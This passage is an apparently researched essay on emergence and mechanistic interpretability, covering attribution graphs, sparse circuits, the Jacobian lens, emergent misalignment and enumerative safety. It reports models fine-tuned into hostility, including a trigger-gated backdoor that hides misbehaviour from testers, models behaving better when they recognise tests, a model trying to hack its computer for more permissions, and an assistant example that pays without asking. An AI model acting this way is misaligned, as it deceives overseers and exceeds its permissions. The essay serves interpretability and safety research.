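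The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

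The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but such experiments are coarse tests of the whole graph. The researchers change groups of features at once, often by large amounts, and Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and the features before that layer can only respond as the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. In a more systematic check on the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first. Predictions for the next layer were reasonably good, but errors grew quickly over later layers.

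An addition problem shows how precise such predictions can be. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one group of features computes the last digit of the sum and another computes its approximate size. After Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

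An attribution graph can explain an output only after the run, because its activations, attention patterns and error terms all come from that run. It also does not save computation, since the replacement model keeps all the attention layers and has to determine which of its millions of features are active. Researchers can, however, use the graph to predict with some success what an altered run will produce.

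### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and their published examples are all successes. Even in those examples, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The method often fails when the important step is the choice of which token to attend to. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph also showed only that the model had copied the letter of the correct option, not how it had identified that option. *Tracing Attention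 Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the graphs.

On unusual inputs, error terms can make up most of the explanation. The model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with scrambled capital letters. But almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Features can also be too specific to support a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

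A description of how features interact on every prompt would be closer to a derivation. The weights between transcoder features do not depend on the prompt, so in principle researchers could read them without running the model. But almost any two features have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these meaningless connections by checking how often two features are active together, which again requires many runs. They had the most success with two-digit addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 problems.

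They showed by argument alone that no feature that reads both numbers directly can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so the model needs intermediate features. The input to such a feature is a sum of two parts, one for each number. Suppose the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four parts make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also be active on at least one of those, neither of which equals 5. The argument resembles the proof that one unit cannot compute exclusive-or. It applies to all inputs, but it rules out a mechanism rather than predicting an answer.

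Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. They suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. This fits the view that individual answers are weakly emergent. But the complexity belongs to a description that uses one particular set of features, and a better set might allow a shorter description.

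### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose parts are easier to follow, instead of looking for better features in an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections.

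The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that still did the task well with all the others frozen at their average activations. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task collapsed.

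One circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold and promotes two closing brackets if the average is higher. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the circuit gives the following answers:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
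|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| List within a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long list within a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make both of these mistakes, and it did. Long lists caused errors in the isolated circuit, the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced.

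The researchers made these predictions before the run, for new kinds of input, from an understanding of the parts. To the extent that the predictions hold, the model's choice of bracket is a resultant property. However, the researchers had already used many runs to isolate the circuit. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified account have 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. Tracing without examples looked more promising for a simpler circuit that closes quotation marks, because it uses only 9 of its parts' 41 connections. Neither circuit has a guaranteed bound like those in the compact proofs for smaller networks.

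*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

Wolfram expected that networks would lose their abilities if they were made understandable. The results of Gao and colleagues partly support this. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. But enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They manually interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and they acknowledge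 that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple functions that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

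### Words in the middle layers

A newer method reads some of a large model's intermediate results without tracing how the model computed them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activations that could lead a model to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

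For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*).

Here *h*(*ℓ*) is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*. Multiplying an activation by *J*(*ℓ*) and then applying the model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens because a table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian.

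Researchers told the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers, "seven" at later ones, and the next piece of the word in the last few. The calculation did not appear in the copied sentence.

In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". To see how much depended on these directions, they split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.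 When they also prevented the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, its effect disappeared.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a model with these directions suppressed still writes fluently and draws many automatic inferences but struggles with more complex reasoning. They compare the directions to the small part of brain activity that, according to global workspace theory in neuroscience, is available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the comparison for general readers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

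The lens can sometimes predict an answer partway through the run. In one case, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and wrote the beginning of a reply in which the model claimed to have noticed one. The most probable next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown at a comma in the user's message. Reading the lens takes less computation than completing the forward pass, because a single table replaces all the remaining layers. But it still requires running the earlier layers, and readings from about the first third of the model are mostly noise. The lens also handles only single-token concepts, and a list of concepts does not determine which sentence the model will write.

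### Effective variables

People can often predict how a large system will behave without following its parts. Engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and a few equations for pressure and flow describe water without reference to its molecules. Under Wolfram's account of pockets of reducibility, the same may be possible for neural networks.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that claims of emergence in language models require coarse-grained variables that explain or predict behaviour and "screen off" the weights and activations. A variable screens off the details beneath it if, once the variable is known, knowing those details would not improve the prediction. A sudden rise in a test score or a surprising new skill is not enough, because both concern outward behaviour and may have many different internal causes.

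Krakauer and colleagues' criterion is almost the opposite of Bedau's. If a few variables are enough to predict what a model will do, Krakauer and colleagues count that as evidence of emergence. For Bedau, it is a possible shortcut around simulation, which would count against emergence. A system can still meet both definitions if researchers have to simulate it to learn which higher-level pattern will form, but can then easily predict the pattern's future, as with gliders in the Game of Life.

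Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergence in physics, where many simple, identical parts produce complex structure, from emergence in systems that learn. A network has taken in a huge amount of structured information, and training has adjusted each weight individually. If it only matched every detail of its data, it would need no simplified internal model, and its abilities would be no more emergent than those of a hand-written program. One candidate for a simplified model comes from a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found that its activations represented the state of the board. But Krakauer and colleagues note that a later study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the model uses it. They regard the case for emergence in language models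 as suggestive but incomplete, and they cite the complexity that Lindsey and colleagues found as evidence against it.

The lens directions that Gurnee and colleagues later described come closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. A few of these directions nearly screen off the rest of the activation for predicting which sport the model will name, since the rest has no effect once the researchers hold those directions fixed. They do not screen it off for predicting how the model will phrase a sentence, because most of the processing that determines phrasing happens outside them.

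Berenstain adds to Bedau's definition the requirement that the macrostate be algorithmically compressible, a low threshold that excludes only complete randomness. She borrows a further condition from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who require that a real pattern extend to cases nobody has observed yet. For example, many curves can fit a share's past prices, but an investor needs one that also fits next month's prices.

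The two halves of this definition need different evidence. Researchers can show that a pattern is compressible by producing one description shorter than a full list of its details. For a language model, they can propose such a regularity and test it on new prompts, but the claim that no shortcut exists usually remains a conjecture. Berenstain notes that people can predict weakly emergent patterns by studying the patterns themselves, even when they cannot predict them from the parts.

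### Emergent misalignment

A discovery from 2025 is a good test of these definitions because it surprised researchers at first, and they later found part of the mechanism. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, answered with code that contained security flaws the answers did not mention.

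The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, which here means harmful or hostile to people. These included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. Other models changed similarly, though most changed less.

The flawed code alone did not cause the change, because fine-tuning on the same kind of code did not make the model hostile when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. It then misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would not have noticed the misbehavior.

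Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Their paper reproduces the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so unlike abilities that are "emergent" in the machine-learning sense, it does not depend on large size.

Later work found that much of the misbehaviour depends on a few directions in the activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model by training only nine small additions to its weights, each of which could change the activations along only one direction. Six of them contributed to misbehaviour in general, and two only to misbehaviour on the subject of the fine-tuning data. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from one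 fine-tuned model. Removing this direction from the activations of models fine-tuned on other data greatly reduced their misbehaviour too.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar result with sparse autoencoders in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to characters with bad intentions. One, which they call the toxic persona, influenced the misbehaviour most, and its activity helped them predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make a model behave normally again.

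Whether the misbehaviour counts as emergent depends on the definition, and for some definitions on the date:

| Definition | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: strong | No | No |
| Chalmers: weak | Yes | Less so, for people who know the explanation |
| Bedau: weak | Plausible, since nobody knew a shortcut | Open for single answers, less plausible for the overall tendency |
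| Berenstain | Plausible, since there was a clear pattern and no known shortcut | As for Bedau |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Not shown | Partly shown |

The misbehaviour was never strongly emergent, because the finished weights and the question determine the probability of every answer.

The first reports fit Chalmers's weak sense of emergence well, but whether a result is unexpected depends on the observer. Someone who knows only the rules of gradient descent would presumably still be surprised today that a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gives bad answers on other subjects too. A researcher who has read the later papers would expect this, although the models have not changed.

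The explanation could not change whether the misbehaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, only how likely that seems. The experts' surprise is poor evidence on this point because it concerned what training would produce, while Bedau's question is whether one can derive the finished model's answers from its weights without running it. Removing a direction shows that it matters, but does not provide such a derivation. Predicting misbehaviour from the toxic persona's activity comes closer, but measuring that activity requires running the model. The prediction also relies on experience with other fine-tuned models, much as the forecasts about 2-2 Life relied on experience. Still, it suggests that the overall tendency to misbehave may have a fairly simple derivation, even if individual answers have none.

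Berenstain's extra condition was met from the start. The share of hostile answers varied strongly between questions and was only about 6% on a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. But the tendency to give hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code also appeared in the wider set, and describing this tendency takes far less space than listing the answers.

The first experiments recorded only behaviour, which is not enough to establish emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. Later experiments identified a small number of internal variables that influence answers on many subjects and recur in different fine-tuned models. This explanation makes the misbehaviour less emergent in Chalmers's weak sense but more emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. It does not fully meet their criteria, however, because the same fine-tuned model gives hostile answers to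 some questions and ordinary ones to others, and nobody has shown that the few known variables alone, without further details of the activations, determine which answers will be hostile.

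## What each kind of emergence implies for bottom-up understanding

Soligo and colleagues greatly reduced the misbehaviour of several fine-tuned models by removing one direction from their activations, but nobody could use that direction to predict which questions would get a hostile answer. Researchers can therefore know enough about a network's parts to change its behaviour but far too little to predict it, so how much emergence matters depends on their purpose.

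### Four uses of understanding

Researchers might want to explain an output after the fact by identifying the parts and connections that led to it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". They might want to predict an output without running the network, as anyone can do for modular addition by adding the two numbers. They might also want to support a universal claim, such as that a model never outputs a certain word, or to change the network's behaviour by editing its parts.

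Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and accident investigators often explain crashes that nobody could have predicted.

If a property is resultant, all four uses are possible in principle. A derivation from the weights usually shows what different weights would do, so an engineer can calculate the effect of an edit in advance. In the exclusive-or network, for example, arithmetic alone shows that changing one weight from −2 to −1 produces "or". But each property needs its own derivation. A proof that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs does not identify the inputs it gets wrong. A derivation may also be far too long for anyone to follow, as ARC expects its own explanations to be.

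Weak emergence in Chalmers's sense excludes none of the four, because it depends only on what an observer expects. It does affect which questions people ask. Someone who does not expect a behaviour will not look for a shortcut to it, state a universal claim about it or search for parts to edit. Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list of features would help with such "unknown unknowns", since a person reading through it might notice things they had not thought to look for.

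Weak emergence in Bedau's sense rules out prediction without running the network, by definition. Explanation after the fact remains possible, because a simulation yields a complete history of causes, though a person may not be able to follow it. Editing remains possible too, but one has to run the edited system to find out what the edit does. The R pentomino grows irregularly for 1,103 steps. If someone deletes its lowest cell, this happens instead:

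```
original   edited     step 1     step 2
. . .      . . .      . . .      . # .
. # #      . # #      # # #      # . #
# # .      # # .      # # #      # . #
. # .      . . .      . . .      . # .
```

The ring of six cells at step 2 never changes again. The edit works very well, but we learn this by following the edited pattern, which takes only two steps here. Engineers can likewise remove a direction from a network, run the edited network on a sample of inputs, and keep the edit if they like the results, but this doesn't guarantee similar results on other inputs.

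A claim about all of a network's inputs may have a short proof even if the network's individual outputs are weakly emergent. If the claim itself is weakly emergent, the only way to derive it is to try every input, and there are far too many to try.

If a property were strongly emergent, researchers could not derive it from the parts, however much work they did. They could still study the whole, as Broad's chemists studied silver chloride, and find laws connecting the property to the parts. If Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent, anaesthetists already do something like this when they reliably make patients unconscious with drugs. A network's outputs are not strongly emergent, so this case matters only to someone who hopes to learn from the weights whether a model is conscious.

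| Kind of property | Explaining it afterwards | Predicting it without running the network | Supporting a universal claim | Changing it by editing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resultant | Yes, though perhaps not in a form people can follow | Yes | Yes, if the claim itself is resultant | Yes, often with effects one can calculate in advance |
| Weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense | Yes | Not ruled out | Not ruled out, once someone thinks of the claim | Yes, once someone knows what to change |
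| Weakly emergent in Bedau's sense | Yes, as a step-by-step history | No | Only by trying every input, if the claim itself is weakly emergent | Yes, by trial |
| Strongly emergent | Only with laws learned from the whole | Only with such laws | Not from the parts alone | By trial, or with such laws |

### The premises of enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues proposed enumerative safety as a way to support universal claims about a model by listing all its features. They do not set out a formal argument and call such a list only a significant step, but the reasoning needs three premises:

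1. Researchers can find all of the model's features.
2. A dangerous behaviour requires a feature that they can recognise.
3. They can check, for every possible input, that this feature is absent or inactive.

Finding all the features is largely a matter of computing power. Elhage and colleagues apply a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals that are mostly zero from a few measurements. It implies that a layer with *m* dimensions, whose features are each active with probability *p*, can store at most *m*/(*p* ln(1/*p*)) features, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 dimensions and features that are active on one token in a million, the limit is roughly 700 million. Such rare features are plausible, since language models can give facts about people mentioned less often than that in text. The full list would be finite but much longer than the largest dictionary for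 Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million features.

No kind of emergence prevents researchers from listing features, which are patterns in activations that follow from the base, but it is harder to know whether the list is complete. Researchers find features by running the network on a sample, so they miss any feature that was never active in it. If a hidden trigger occurs once in a trillion tokens, a sample of eight billion tokens will probably not contain it. The claim that there are no further features is also a universal claim, and if it has no shortcut derivation, the first premise has the same problem as the conclusion it supports.

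In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues themselves raise a simpler objection to the premise about recognisable features. A model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so a capable model will almost certainly have features for deception. They suggest more careful claims, for instance that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. Claims of this kind depend on how features are connected rather than on which features exist.

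Chalmers's weak emergence threatens this premise because someone reading the list may misjudge what a feature does. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions, and when it did, researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Although these features were about danger, they made the model safer. When researchers blocked them, the model became even more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them in thoughts such as "this is risky, so I shouldn't do it".

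Bedau's weak emergence gives more reason to doubt the same premise, because a behaviour that arises from a long series of interactions may have no feature of its own.

Superposition also threatens the last premise. "This feature is never active" is a universal claim about one part of the network, and deciding such claims is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general. Superposition makes them harder to check. Suppose 100 unrelated features each have a useless connection of strength 0.05 to a dangerous feature, which is active when their contributions add up to more than 1. An ordinary text might activate three of them at 0.4, which contributes 0.06. A strange text that activates all 100 at 0.4 contributes 2, enough to activate the dangerous feature. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input more than tripled as superposition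 formed. They are hesitant to say how much of this vulnerability superposition explains in real networks.

If a behaviour were strongly emergent, even a perfect list of features would not imply it. A network's outputs are not strongly emergent, but a list of features leaves out the external facts that make a statement true or deceptive.

### Two harmless features and a third behaviour

Suppose an assistant handles a company's email. One feature, *a*, is active when a message contains an invoice, and another, *b*, when a message is urgent. Both range from 0 to 1. The assistant can either pay an invoice at once or ask for permission first, and the score for paying exceeds the score for asking by

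*s* = 0.6*a* + 0.6*b* − 0.9.

| Message | *a* | *b* | *s* | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | Asks first |
| Urgent message without an invoice | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | Asks first |
| Urgent invoice | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Pays without asking |

A list of the features alone would not alarm a reader, because neither feature is dangerous and there is no feature for paying without permission. A reader who also knows the connections can see that the assistant pays without asking exactly when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.5. The behaviour is resultant with respect to the two features. An engineer can also prevent it by changing −0.9 to −1.3. Since *s* can then never exceed −0.1, the assistant will ask first whatever the message.

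With 34 million features, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs that might combine in this way. Researchers who know the connections don't have to examine every pair, because they can start from the score for paying and work backwards to whatever affects it. In a real model, the proof would be much harder, because thousands of features may affect one score and their activations may have no fixed upper limit. But the difficulty would come from the number of parts, and a joint effect of two features does not by itself require simulation.

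Now suppose the two features are never active in the same forward pass. The assistant reads one message at a time and keeps notes. When an invoice arrives, it pays if its notes contain "routine" and otherwise writes "invoice open". When an urgent message arrives, it writes "routine" if its notes contain "invoice open" and otherwise writes nothing.

| Order of messages | After the first | After the second | After the third |
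|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, invoice, urgent | Invoice open | Invoice open | Routine |
| Urgent, invoice, invoice | No notes | Invoice open | Invoice open |
| Invoice, urgent, invoice | Invoice open | Routine | Pays without asking |

The same three messages lead to an unauthorised payment in only one of the three orders. Researchers who had confirmed that the two features are never active together would have missed this, because the notes carry the effect of one feature to a later pass.

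Even this behaviour has a shortcut. The assistant pays without asking if and only if an invoice, an urgent message and another invoice arrive in that order, with any number of messages in between. This rule applies equally to three messages or a million, so a long rollout alone does not make behaviour weakly emergent. The rule is simple because the notes can be in only three states.

A language model can write anything in its notes, and each pass can respond to any detail of them. The number of possible states soon becomes enormous, and nobody knows of a comparably simple rule. Since rollouts can carry out the same long calculations as ordinary programs, it would be surprising if such a rule always existed. Without one, an investigator could still read the notes after an unauthorised payment and explain how it came about. An engineer could train the model not to write "routine", but would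 have to run it to see whether it now wrote something else with the same effect. The company probably couldn't establish the universal claim for the model alone, but it could guarantee it by adding a short separate program that blocks every payment without a recorded permission, because people can check a short program line by line.

### The case from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the bottom-up approach is wrong in principle. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule to predict the weather, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. AI models are also complex systems, with many weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of parts. They conclude that researchers should start from higher-level patterns.

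The essay, which appeared in AI Frontiers, describes emergent properties as ones that appear at a certain level of complexity and are absent from a smaller number of the same components. This is close to nominal emergence, and a nominally emergent property need not be hard to derive, as the exclusive-or network shows. The comparison with the weather even suggests the opposite of weak emergence in Bedau's sense, since meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have a shortcut to what they want to know. If large models have similar laws, looking for them from the top down may well be easier, but then the essay's disagreement with bottom-up research would be about method.

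Another of Hendrycks and Hiscott's arguments does concern emergence. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into the kilobyte or so of explanation that a person can keep in mind. If that were possible, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

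Modular addition shows that a network can be far more complicated than the task it performs. But a language model has learned a vast number of facts and patterns of behaviour, and it is hard to believe that a paragraph could replace them. The argument is therefore convincing for a model's behaviour as a whole, but weaker for a single output, which may depend on only a small part of what the model has learned.

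The argument from size matters again for universal claims, such as the claim that a model never does a certain thing. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a compressed account leaves out edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often lie. An explanation that covers 99% of a model's behaviour may therefore be excellent for most purposes but useless for supporting a universal claim. Whether a full account has to be almost as large as the model is a question about weak emergence that nobody has answered for language models.

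The rest of their case consists of disappointing results. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. In 2020 researchers replaced layers of the network with random values and found that some of these maps barely changed. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of such work roughly nonexistent.

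A method can fail on a network that works in a simple way, so these failures are better evidence about the methods than about emergence. In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts disputes the claim of no returns, arguing that interpretability has led to many improvements. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a classifier's decisions to its inputs to build the best image classifier of its time. In most of his examples, some insight into a network's workings helped engineers build or steer a better one. These examples are good evidence that partial understanding is useful, but they do not help settle universal claims.

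Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. With this approach, researchers can still edit a network but largely give up on tracing its mechanisms.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, gives the opposite advice. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares studying a model from the outside to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. Programmers who use a debugger to inspect the program's internal state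 often see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, and he argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao proposes testing an explanation of when features are active by replacing the real activations with those the explanation predicts and seeing whether the model performs worse. For circuits, he proposes causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activations in ways that should make no difference if their account of the circuit is right. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to use weaker measures. He sees this as room for progress.

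As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with a well-known circuit from 2022. The older circuit used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, to account for one simple behaviour, and it did not cover the MLP layers. The circuits in weight-sparse transformers explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be simple instead of explaining existing ones. He hopes that researchers can next produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says the path to OpenAI's most powerful models is long.

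Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, and a reader's comment under his post explains why. Nobody can keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if understanding only requires being able to answer any particular question, given enough time, a person can be certain of an answer only after showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. Every explanation is therefore also a universal claim about the rest of the network. If a short argument can rule out hidden structure, the objection is about effort, but more effort will not help if the claim is weakly emergent and the only way to check it is to try every input.

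According to the comment, self-repair makes even approximate answers unreliable. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate. Suppose a part contributes 5 to a score, and after its removal another part's contribution rises from 1 to 4. The score falls by only 2, so a researcher who measures importance by removal will underestimate the first part's contribution by more than half. Self-repair makes models harder to explain and edit, but it is not an obstacle in principle, because researchers can record both contributions before and after the change.

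Every small region of possible inputs could have its own mechanistic explanation without there being one for all inputs together. Simple ReLU networks show how this could happen. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so each input has a short, exact explanation that also holds for nearby inputs. But 300 units can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Even if only a tiny fraction of these occur, nobody could go through them all. Researchers would have to find what the regions have in common, as ARC did with the symmetries of its 32-weight network. Without such structure, they could explain any output after the fact and still be unable to prove a claim about all inputs.

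### The pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of modular addition, now heads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which appeared a few days before Gao's post, he and his colleagues say they have given up on complete reverse engineering. They had already cut back their research on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

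The team's main example is an edit that Anthropic's researchers made to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. The researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

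*The Story So Far* describes a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A probe, which measures how strongly the activations point in a known direction, indicated that the model knew it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. Suppressing this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as following harmful instructions from the operator, but had little effect on others, such as deception. According to the overview, it is unclear how much of the awareness the edit removed. The true rate of misbehaviour might therefore be higher than the measured rate.

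Nanda's team lists several reasons why near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach:

- superposition, especially when it extends across layers;
- errors in sparse autoencoders that show no sign of going away;
- self-repair;
- the high cost of training models to be interpretable;
- models' growing reliance on long rollouts, conversations and outside tools.

The last of these is most clearly connected with weak emergence, because it adds steps whose outcome may depend on everything that came before. The others mostly concern how well present methods work and what resources they need. The errors could be of either kind. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, it picks up concepts that were previously part of the error, which suggests that a bigger one would find more. But if some of the error has no simple pattern, no sparse autoencoder of any size will explain it.

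In a footnote, the team describes a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb, which also affects its performance. The team thinks that interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but has made little progress on the rest, and it is willing to ignore the messy part or merely limit its effects. This is reasonable for explaining typical outputs or editing a model, but a universal claim has to cover the messy part too.

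Nanda accepts this consequence. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends using several imperfect methods that make different errors, to improve the odds of catching a deceptive model rather than to reach near certainty. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But a deceptive model might do something that defeats both monitors, and the combined miss rate would then be higher than 1%.

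Nanda and his colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on complete reverse engineering. But they do not rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment, and they call it "one bet among several". They want most of their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results within two to five, in case powerful AI arrives soon. Gao thinks the same obstacles are worth attacking now. Neither side claims to have shown whether the necessary derivations exist, so they disagree mainly about time, cost and the best use of researchers.

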